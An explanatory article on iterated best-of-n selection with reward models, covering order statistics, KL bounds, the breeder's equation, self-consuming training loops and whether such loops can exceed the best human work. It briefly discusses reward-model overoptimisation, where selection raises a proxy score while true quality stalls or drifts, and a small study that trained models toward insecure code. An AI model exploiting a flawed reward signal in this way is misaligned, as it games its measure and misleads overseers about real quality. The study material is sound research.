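# Repeated best-of-n selection by a reward model, and whether it can surpass the best human outputs

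## What is the proposal, and what would count as surpassing the best human?

Repeated best-of-n selection trains a language model on the best of its own outputs. The model writes ten answers to a prompt, such as a request for a short essay on tides. A second model, the reward model, scores each answer, and engineers keep the highest-scoring one. After doing this for many thousands of prompts, they train the first model on the answers they kept, so that its ordinary answers come to resemble the ones it used to produce one time in ten. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

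Developers already run loops of this kind. Meta built its Llama 2 chat models in five successive versions, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes the method: sample several outputs, keep the one with the highest reward score, fine-tune on the outputs kept this way, and repeat. The early versions relied on selection alone, and Meta added reinforcement learning later. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, classifies the method as "iterative rejection sampling". Its use in practice is little evidence of how far it can go, including whether enough rounds could make a model's ordinary output better than the best human work.

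Put in steps, the hypothetical runs as follows.

1. The base model (the model as it stands before any selection) draws n outputs for each of many prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and only the top-scoring output for each prompt survives. This is best-of-n.
3. Training on the survivors shifts the model until a single draw resembles what it previously took n draws to find. This is distillation.
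4. The new model goes back to step 1. Each pass through the steps is one round.

If each round raises the average output a little and the gains add up, the average should eventually overtake the best human work. For that to happen, the candidates have to differ in quality by the standard that matters, because choosing among ten equally good essays achieves nothing. The reward model has to rank those candidates better than chance. Training has to carry over what made the winners better, not just their length or tone. And the new model has to produce fresh variation, including outputs better than its own new average, or improvement stops after one round.

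Repeated selection needs fresh variation if its gains are to compound rather than stop after a single improvement. Theory so far offers some support both for expecting compounding and for doubting it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, model each round as fine-tuning on outputs that pass a reward filter. In their analysis, a better model gets more of its outputs through the filter, which leads to further improvement, but the improvement eventually saturates.

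*Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, a short personal note looking ahead to 2023, makes the optimistic claim that a model near human level at a task rapidly overtakes people once a reward model for that task exists. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an early amateur trial that went less well, using reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n. It ran 23 rounds of sampling, rating and retraining between November 2019 and January 2020, with about 7,400 human ratings. The resulting tunes won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The experimenter suspected that there were too few ratings, and noted that the reward model performed poorly and was easily fooled by adversarial examples, so the reward model was probably the main weakness.

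### How the parts work

For many tasks, people can say which of two attempts they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on these preferences. People watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, and a neural network learned to give each clip a score that predicted their picks. The network could then score as much behaviour as training required, while people gave feedback on less than 1% of it. Reward models for text are trained in the same way, on pairs of answers.

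The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better.

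*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, explains that training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would change no prediction. No fixed point on the scale therefore marks the best human work. To find where that work falls, someone has to score the best human answers with the same reward model, and then trust those scores in a region where the training data may have held few comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", so the score (the proxy score) and true quality need separate names.

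Best-of-n by itself changes nothing inside the model. It is a filter, but keeping only the winners defines a new distribution of outputs, and researchers measure how far that distribution has moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, draw outputs from the new distribution, take for each the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and average:

KL = average of log( p_new(y) / p_base(y) ), over outputs y drawn from p_new.

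The KL divergence from the base model is zero when the distribution of outputs has not changed. For best-of-n, it depends only on n, provided no two outputs tie. Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that score below a given output. The winner of n draws has density n·u^(n−1) at u, and averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives log n − (n−1)/n. This is 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested up to 60,000 draws, which gives about 10 nats. Drawing more samples therefore moves the output distribution away from the base model slowly.

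Best-of-n also takes a lot of compute, because the model must generate n answers to return one. Distillation avoids this by training the model to produce similar answers in a single attempt. The simplest method is to fine-tune on the winning answers, as Meta did. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model to match the whole best-of-n distribution, using a blend of two KL divergences. One penalises the model for missing outputs that best-of-n would return, and the other for producing outputs that it would not. *Faster WIND* (2024) studies what happens when best-of-n is applied repeatedly, and what the limit of that process is.

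Checking whether true quality has risen would take many new human judgements at every stage. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected outputs with a proxy and scored them with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxy is deliberately smaller because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and a small proxy similarly falls short of a large gold model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

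The arrangement is useful for studying overoptimisation, where further selection raises the proxy score while true quality stalls or falls. It is much less useful for deciding whether an output beats the best human work, because the experiment's measure of true quality is another network's score.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

"Better than humans" can mean several things, some of them easy to achieve. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four meanings, each defined by the squared error that the computer has to match or beat. Suppose Anna and Ben each estimate the same two quantities. Anna's estimates are too high by 1 and 4, and Ben's are too high by 3 and 1.

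| Cunningham's term | The computer's error must be no larger than | Error to beat in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individuals' errors | 6.75 |
| Medium | the error of the averaged answer | 5.125 |
| Strong | the error of the best individual | 5 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best answer to each question | 1 |

Either the medium or the strong standard can be the harder one to meet. If Ben's answers were too low by the same amounts, his errors would partly cancel Anna's, and the averaged answer's error would drop to 1.625 while the best individual's stayed at 5.

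In the hypothetical, the model is superhuman in the super-strong sense. A model that was second best in the world at law, medicine and poetry would beat every individual's average across the three, so it would be superhuman in the strong sense without having produced any work better than the best human work. Essays have no correct answer to measure error from, so the claim has to be restated in terms of quality. It becomes the claim that, averaged over prompts, one ordinary draw from the model is better than the best human answer to each prompt.

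Even so, the wording is open to interpretation. "The best human" could mean the best answer from fifty professionals given an hour each, or the best answer anyone has ever written, which is a higher bar. The claim also concerns the model's ordinary output, so a model does not meet it if only its best output in a thousand beats every human.

On some tasks, surpassing humans in the super-strong sense is also impossible by definition. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence. If a sentence means what the average person takes it to mean, no machine can understand it better than people do. He adds that many benchmarks use human labels as the correct answers, so a model that surpassed its labellers would be marked wrong. This limit applies less to essays and designs, because people may prefer something that none of them could have made.

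### What imitation can do without selection

A model does not need a reward model to beat some of the people it learned from, and a fair test of repeated selection has to set those gains aside. Cunningham describes five ways it can happen. The simplest is noise: people give scattered answers, and a model that consistently gives the typical answer avoids the scatter. Another is specialisation. People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to a question about water will sound like a hydrologist. (It will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.)

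Interpolation goes further because it can yield answers that nobody had. In Cunningham's formal version, an answer is a sum of hidden weights with plus or minus signs. One person has seen w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and w₁ − w₂ + w₃ and can work out w₂. Another has seen w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and w₁ + w₂ − w₃ and can work out w₃. Neither can compute w₁ − w₂ − w₃, but a model trained on both people's records can.

A model's priors, the assumptions it brings to its data, might also let it fit a pattern in human records that the people who kept them never noticed. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* makes this case with the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars without finding the law behind them. A model that had to predict his next entry would do better the more it captured of how planets move. That seems right in principle, but the same page also notes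 that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

Cunningham's remaining mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can recognise a persuasive paragraph without being able to explain what makes it persuasive or to write one on demand. A reward model that predicts their judgements has absorbed some of that knowledge, and searching for outputs that the model scores highly makes use of it. Cunningham thinks that noise reduction and specialisation cannot reach the super-strong standard, and that reaching it would take interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. Repeated selection depends mostly on tacit knowledge for any gains beyond those from imitation. When he wrote, he had found little clear evidence of superhuman performance from imitation in practice.

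The clearest demonstration that a model can outperform the players it imitates comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers (the kind of neural network behind current language models) on games from the site Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the game record character by character, without a board, the rules or any information about the players' strength. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

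The result depended on temperature. At temperature 1, a model picks moves in proportion to their predicted probability, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely one. At 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their training data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, plain imitation cannot surpass the best source. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 reproduces the mixture of its sources, so its expected result is their average, which cannot exceed the best source's result. Low temperature avoids this limit by turning the mixture into a majority vote. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a novice on stage while an auditorium of weak players shout out moves. Each player blunders occasionally, but rarely on the same move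 as the others, so the move that most of them shout is usually sound.

Measurements on the model capped at 1000 are consistent with that explanation. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much of the gain concentrated in a few positions. The failure at 1500 is also consistent with it, though the evidence is weaker. The researchers found less variety in the stronger players' moves, and they suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated player.

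*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in text about invented facts. A model trained on the writing of 100 simulated experts, who each had only a fifth of the facts right and made independent errors, answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

None of this matches the best humans. A rating of 1500 is about average, and beating every player in the training data is superhuman only in Cunningham's strong sense, and here the players being compared are weak. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors is not evidence of solutions a human expert could not devise.

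If nine of ten essays take the usual line and the tenth has a better idea, selection by a good judge favours the tenth, whereas a low temperature favours the usual line. A poor judge may pick the tenth even when its idea is bad. Training on winners also tends to concentrate a model's outputs, as a low temperature does, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Researchers who credit selection with a gain should therefore compare the trained model with the base model at both a low temperature and its usual setting.

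## How much does each round gain, and do the gains add up?

One round of selection gains more when the model draws more candidates and when those candidates vary more in quality. Suppose the reward model is perfect, so its score always equals true quality, and the quality of the base model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the answers' grades had an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of the grades would lie between 50 and 70.

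The average quality of the best of n draws, in standard deviations above the mean, is then

E(n) = n ∫ x · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. A draw of quality x wins if the other n−1 draws all fall below x, which happens with probability Φ(x)^(n−1). The factor n is there because any of the draws could be the winner. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general version of the formula that also covers the second-best draw, the third-best and so on. People usually evaluate the integral numerically. A University of Washington table lists 1.53875 as the expected value of the best of ten draws.

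| Draws (n) | Average winner, in standard deviations above the mean | Standard deviation among winners | √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.30 | 4.29 |

The examiner's average grade for the winner would be about 75 with ten draws and about 98 with 10,000. The first ten draws add 1.54 standard deviations, the next 90 add 0.97, and the 9,000 that take the total from 1,000 to 10,000 add only 0.61. The winner's average grows roughly as √(2 log n), although *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes this expression as an upper bound and a poor estimate for small n. It also gives an average of only about 6.45 standard deviations for the winner of ten billion draws.

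The winners also vary less as n grows. The third column comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. After best-of-10, the winners vary 59% as much as the original answers, so the next round has less variation to select from.

### How far selection moves the model

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula for best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n, is only an upper bound for a model with finitely many possible outputs. Many researchers had treated it as exact. In the paper's example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward model prefers 1. Selection can at most double the probability of answering 1, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

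The gap arises when the model is likely to draw the same best answer more than once, because extra draws then change little. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ if no single output has a probability above δ. With ten draws and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0002 nats. Essays easily meet this condition, unlike one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and each score belongs to a single output. After many rounds, a model may have come to favour a handful of answers, in which case the formula overstates how much another round changes it.

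Mroueh also relates the KL divergence to the gain. If the tails of the quality distribution are no fatter than a normal distribution's, no method of selection or training can raise the average by more than

spread × √(2 × KL).

At the same KL divergence from the base model as best-of-10, the limit on the gain is 1.67 standard deviations, and best-of-10 achieves 1.54. For best-of-10,000, the limit is 4.05 and the gain is 3.85. A better algorithm could therefore improve only slightly on best-of-n at the same KL divergence.

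Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, reach a similar conclusion about win rate, the probability that a new output beats a fresh draw from the base model. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1), or 91% for ten draws, because the selected output loses only if the fresh draw is the best of all n+1 draws, and each is equally likely to be the best. Gui and colleagues calculated the highest win rate any distribution could achieve at a given KL divergence and found that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of it. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum is about 67.6%.

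Win rate against the base model is a poor gauge of later rounds. It is 99.9% for best-of-1,000 and cannot rise much with 10,000 draws, even though average quality still rises by 0.61 standard deviations. A model can also beat the base model nearly every time without coming close to the best human work.

### Exact copying and restored spread

Whether gains add up depends on what training does to the spread. Suppose first that training copies the winners' distribution exactly and that the reward model stays fixed. Let F(x) be the share of the base model's outputs with quality x or lower. The best of n draws has quality x or lower only if all n do, so the winners' distribution function is F(x)^n. The second round starts from that distribution and raises it to the power n again:

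(F^n)^n = F^(n²).

After t rounds, the reward's distribution function is F^(n^t), where F is the base model's. One round of best-of-n^t from the base model gives the same distribution. Similarly, suppose a hundred people play in ten groups of ten, the ten winners then play one another, and the better player always wins. The second stage finds the best of the original hundred but doesn't improve anyone's play.

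Suppose instead that each new model's answers vary around their average as much as the base model's did. Each round then starts with the same bell curve, shifted up by the previous gain. Best-of-10 adds 1.54 standard deviations every round, so the total gain grows linearly with the number of rounds.

If 1,000 people answer a prompt, and their answers have the same average and spread as the base model's, their best answer will lie, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. To compare the two cases, the next table shows a model's scores over four rounds of best-of-10, in units of the base model's standard deviation.

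| Round | Average with exact copying | Average with restored spread | Draws per prompt so far | Single round equivalent to exact copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 10 | best of 10 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 3.08 | 20 | best of 100 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 4.62 | 30 | best of 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 6.16 | 40 | best of 10,000 |

With exact copying, the model matches the best of the 1,000 people in the third round and surpasses that person in the fourth. With restored spread, it is just short of that person's level after two rounds and well above it after three.

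Four rounds take 40 draws per prompt in both cases, plus four rounds of training. A single round of best-of-10,000 would match the exact-copying result but would take 250 times as many draws, so repetition is worthwhile even if it only saves computation. Matching the restored-spread result in a single round would take about 1.5 billion draws per prompt from the base model, which is impractical.

The example favors the model by assuming that its answers vary as much as people's. If they had the same average but varied only half as much, the human mark would lie 6.48 of the model's standard deviations above the mean. With exact copying, the model would then need eleven rounds to pass the mark, because ten rounds are equivalent to taking the best of ten billion draws, which averages 6.45 standard deviations above the mean. If the spread were restored after each round, it would need five rounds.

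Real training could fall between these cases or do worse than either. If each round keeps 80% of the model's spread, the gains shrink by a fifth each time and their total approaches 7.7 standard deviations, still far above the best of the 1,000 people. If each round halves the spread, the total never exceeds 3.08, and the model never matches that person. Exact copying keeps 59% of the spread in the first round, and the share it keeps rises each round (to 73% in the second and 82% in the third), so the total keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Training that narrows the model's range more than selection does could stop progress altogether.

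The shape of the quality distribution also matters. Mroueh points out that the square-root relationship between gain and KL divergence comes from the tails of the base model's distribution, and that only fatter tails can improve on it. In an exponential distribution, very good answers are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Four rounds of best-of-10 with exact copying would then bring the average to 1.93, 4.19, 6.49 and 8.79 standard deviations above the original mean. Later rounds add about 2.3 each, so the gains add up almost linearly even though training introduces nothing new. If quality were instead spread evenly between a worst and a best possible answer, the total gain could never exceed 1.73 standard deviations. Nobody knows which shape fits the quality of essays, and we can learn little about the far end of the distribution from ten or a hundred samples.

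Exact copying is also hard. A round of best-of-10 should make an answer from the top ten-thousandth of the distribution almost ten times as likely, but ten draws for any one prompt will almost never include such an answer. The model therefore has to generalise from ordinary winners across many prompts to extraordinary answers. If it doesn't, the far tail does not rise with the average, and the next rounds gain less than the table suggests. If it generalises well, it might produce better answers than exact copying would, which is one way the spread could recover.

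### How well training copies the winners

The BOND paper, by Sessa and colleagues, gives an exact formula for how best-of-n selection changes an answer's probability. The answer's probability under the base model is multiplied by two factors. The first is the share of base-model outputs that are no better than the answer, raised to the power n−1, and the second is a correction for repeats. BOND estimates the share by drawing more answers to the same prompt, 16 in the early experiments, and counting how many the reward model ranks no higher. A model can then learn to imitate best-of-n from the rank of any answer, without waiting for rare winners.

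Sessa and colleagues base an iterated version on the fact that repeated rounds are equivalent to one large round. They keep a frozen copy of the model, called the anchor, and train the working model to imitate the best of two draws from the anchor. They then replace the anchor with the improved model and repeat. This gives the effect of a large n without having to choose n in advance or generate thousands of answers per prompt.

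In an experiment on a model that summarises news articles, runs that distilled a single best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 levelled off, with the smallest n levelling off first. Iterated runs using only two or four draws kept raising the reward. But at the same KL divergence from the original model, the iterated and single-stage runs achieved about the same reward. Repetition moved the model further along the same curve of reward against KL divergence, as exact copying predicts.

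With the Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, Sessa and colleagues replaced the periodic updates with an anchor that followed the working model continuously. For the larger model, they report that the reward kept rising and the KL divergence grew linearly. If each round copied best-of-2 exactly, the KL divergence should grow linearly, by about log 2 (0.69 nats) per round. If the spread were fully restored, it would grow with the square of the number of rounds. The linear growth is weak evidence for exact copying, because the measured KL divergence includes every change in the text, not only changes in quality. The reported rewards are also the reward model's own scores. Side-by-side comparisons favoured the resulting model over one trained with standard reinforcement learning, but did not include the best human writing.

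Simpler training can transfer much less. Gui and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt from Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used an existing reward model as the ground truth. When they fine-tuned the model only on the winners, as in the simplest form of distillation, it improved only marginally. Training only on the contrast between the best and worst of the eight worked better, but the model tended to write very long answers. Their method, BoNBoN, combines the two and reached a win rate of around 85% against the base model, close to the 89% that perfect copying of best-of-8 would give. Other methods with comparable win rates nearly doubled the average length of the answers.

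The poor result for plain fine-tuning comes from one small model and two tasks, dialogue and summarisation. Gui and colleagues attribute it to inefficient use of data, so more prompts might have helped. Still, choosing better answers does not guarantee that the next model will produce them.

### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders face a similar problem when they keep the best individuals of each generation and want to predict how much better the next will be. Their standard formula, the breeder's equation, can take this form:

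gain = selection intensity × accuracy × spread.

The gain in quality from one round is selection intensity × accuracy × spread. Selection intensity is how far the selected candidates' scores lie above the average score, in standard deviations. For best-of-10 from a bell curve, it is 1.54. Accuracy is the correlation between score and true quality, and spread is the standard deviation of true quality. With a perfect reward model and a spread of 10 grade points, one round gains 1.54 × 1 × 10, or about 15 points. If the accuracy were 0.5, the gain would be half that.

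Selective breeding improves the next generation only through inherited differences. A cow that gave more milk because she had better feed will not pass that advantage to her calves. Similarly, a language model's training may fail to transfer part of the winners' advantage. The equation in this form assumes that training transfers the whole advantage, but the plain fine-tuning of Gui and colleagues fell well short of that.

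The equation also accounts for most of the slowdown under exact copying. With the spread down to 0.59 after the first round, it predicts a second gain of 1.54 × 0.59, or 0.91. The actual gain is slightly higher, at 0.97, because the winners' distribution now has a longer tail on the good side.

A small experiment, done as a five-week course project, applied the same arithmetic to real training loops. The author fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the author trained the model on those two. The author then used new prompts to measure how strongly the model showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, the score was based on the model's answers to questions about its coding habits, not on code it wrote.

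The simplest prediction was that the model's next value would equal the average of the answers the judge had kept. Over 340 rounds, it was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a prediction of no change. Spread multiplied by the judge's correlation with the trait accounted for about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set of six. That product omits selection intensity, but this makes little difference because the intensity is close to 1 (the best two of six draws from a bell curve average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean).

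Measurements from the first round alone also predicted where a run would end, with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Most of the movement came in the first rounds, and then the runs levelled off. In one run that had stalled, adding base-model answers to the candidates restored the spread, and the trait began to move again. This fits the breeder's equation, but it was only a single trial.

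Neither trait is quality, and a preference for gambling is much easier to shift than the ability to write a good essay. The fixed scale also causes some levelling off by itself, because a model that always chooses the gamble has no spread left and can't increase the trait further. Much of the remaining forecast error arose because the judge's correlation with the trait changed as training changed the answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this change was enough to make the trait rise in some runs and fall in others. The experiment supports spread and accuracy as the right quantities to measure, but it doesn't show whether quality would keep rising over many rounds.

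### What the loop converges to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove where a loop of this kind ends up. Their motivating example is an image generator that shows a user four pictures and keeps the one the user picks, which later models may then train on. They assume that a person sees K candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options. Candidates with higher reward are more likely to be picked, whereas best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring one.

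The proof assumes that the new model copies the distribution of picks perfectly. It also assumes that the reward has a ceiling, r*, which is the highest level the starting model can come arbitrarily close to. Under these assumptions, each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K−1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / e^(r*).

Like the breeder's equation, the formula implies that there is no gain without variance. Suppose a model makes two kinds of picture in equal numbers, and people prefer the better kind two times out of three when they see one of each. If users choose between two pictures in each round, the better kind's share rises from 50% to 58%, 66%, 74% and 80% over four rounds. Progress slows as the worse kind becomes rare, because more of the choices are between two pictures of the same kind.

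Over many rounds, the average of e^r approaches its ceiling and the variance of e^r falls to zero. If the starting model gives some probability to outputs at the ceiling, the loop converges to a distribution over only those outputs, in the same proportions as in the starting model. *Faster WIND* proves a related result for best-of-n itself. When training uses only the winners, repeated rounds converge to a distribution that no other distribution can beat more than half the time, so all the probability is on the highest-scoring outputs. The proof assumes that the base model gives every possible output some probability.

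These theorems support the optimistic case in one respect, because the average keeps rising until it reaches the best that the starting model can produce. The starting model determines how good that ceiling is and how many rounds it takes to reach it. The variance's fall to zero also depends on the ceiling. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in the limit of very large K, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, and then rescales. If rewards followed a bell curve with no ceiling, each round would move the whole curve up by its variance and leave its width unchanged, so the gains would add linearly. That would require an unlimited supply of candidates, including ones far better than any seen before. With finite K, a single round can make an output at most K times as likely.

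Adding other data to each round prevents collapse, but it can also limit the gain. Ferbach and colleagues consider training on a mixture of picked outputs and reference data, which can be real data or outputs from the starting model. The average reward then stays above its starting level. If the ratio λ of picked to reference data is below 1/(K−1), where K is the number of candidates for each pick, the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K−1)). With four candidates and one picked item for every five reference items, that is 0.92 nats. If quality in the reference data follows a bell curve, Mroueh's limit then implies that the average can rise at most about 1.35 standard deviations above the starting point, however many rounds follow, which is less than the gain from a single round of best-of-10.

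The linear gains in the worked example require variety around the model's new average, but old data restores variety around the old one. Reference data containing work better than the model's current output would help more, but some of the improvement would then come from imitating that work.

Later theory supports using outside data to keep the loop stable. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to people with different tastes and argues that such reference data is necessary. Loops that feed into one another can behave less predictably. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reports an experiment in which two image models trained partly on each other's pictures. Stronger selection for one model raised that model's reward and lowered the other's.

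Ferbach and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. They started with an image generator trained on the collection's 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, and they used simulated choices to select 2,500 of them for retraining. The reward came from a separate classifier that identified 92.39% of test images correctly.

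In the first experiment, the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. As expected, the average reward rose steadily over ten rounds, and the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes.

The second experiment is more worrying for anyone hoping to improve essays this way. Ferbach and colleagues rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely, so the reward did not deliberately favour any class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became more uneven each round as the average reward rose. If a reward model for essays scores a certain tone or structure slightly higher, selection could likewise make it more and more common, and a rising average score would not reveal the change.

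When Ferbach and colleagues trained on two real images for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the reward rose before levelling off. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) instead proposes alternating between conflicting rewards from round to round so that no single preference dominates. That may preserve variety, but the model will probably improve more slowly on the first reward because half the rounds select for a different one.

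## Can selection reach outputs the starting model would almost never produce?

Best-of-n can only return something the model has already written. If none of ten essays on tides explains them well, even a perfect reward model can only pick one of those ten. Critics conclude that selection only reweights what the base model writes, making its good answers more common without adding new ones.

If the model writes an answer with probability q, finding it takes 1/q draws on average, and n draws include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. When q is one in a million, ten draws include the answer about 0.001% of the time, a million draws include it 63% of the time, and three million include it 95% of the time. For essays, q is the combined probability of every answer that is good enough. In the earlier example where the model's answers varied half as much as people's, the best answer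 from 1,000 people was 6.48 standard deviations above the model's average. On a bell curve, about one answer in 22 billion is that far above average.

In principle, the base model can produce almost any text, because a language model gives some probability to every finite text its vocabulary allows, unless the sampling procedure excludes it (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). The practical limit is coverage, meaning how much probability the base model gives to the desired outputs. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, measure coverage by averaging the ratio of an ideal writer's probability to the model's over the outputs the ideal writer would produce. If the ideal writer always gives one answer, the measure equals 1/q, where q is the model's probability of giving that answer, so a high value means poor coverage. They also restate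 an earlier result that best-of-n gets close to the ideal with a number of draws proportional to this measure.

### What exact copying assumes

Exact copying would make a few rounds equivalent to an enormous number of draws, which seems to overcome the 1/q objection. This result depends on the assumption that training raises the probability of answers that never appear in the training data.

Suppose the best answer to each prompt has a probability of one in a trillion, and each round draws ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts. If the model learned to copy the distribution of selected answers exactly, that probability would rise about tenfold per round and reach 63% after twelve rounds. But the 100,000 draws in a round would not be expected to include one of these best answers until the eighth round, and the chance that any appears in the first seven is about one in ten. Training would therefore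 probably have to make the best answers ten times as likely in each of those seven rounds without an example of one.

The model can learn to produce such rare outputs only by generalising from other examples. Suppose an excellent essay requires 20 good decisions, such as a clear opening and an apt example, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It then writes an excellent essay about once in a million draws. The best of ten essays gets about 13 decisions right. If training on such winners teaches the model to get each decision right 67% of the time, it will write an excellent essay once in 3,000 draws. If it only learned to copy the winners exactly, it would write one once in 100,000 draws. A second round would raise its success rate on each decision to about 83%, and one essay in 40 would be excellent.

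*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for new abilities in mathematical reasoning. Success declines rapidly as chains of reasoning lengthen, which the paper calls the "Multiplicative Barrier". It argues that models overcome this barrier by getting better at steps they can already perform.

The essay example assumes that the reward model scores an essay higher for each good decision, and that each decision helps independently of the others. It also assumes that ordinary winners, taken together, contain every ingredient of an excellent essay. If an excellent essay needs an idea that appears in none of them, even in part, training on the other ingredients won't produce it.

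### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The best evidence on whether training generalises like this comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a mathematics or coding problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Best-of-n distillation trains only on the selected outputs and does not train against the rejected ones, but both methods learn from the model's own outputs.

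In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Their models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and their tasks covered mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

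The following results are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the base model solved 23, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses seem to explain little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems.

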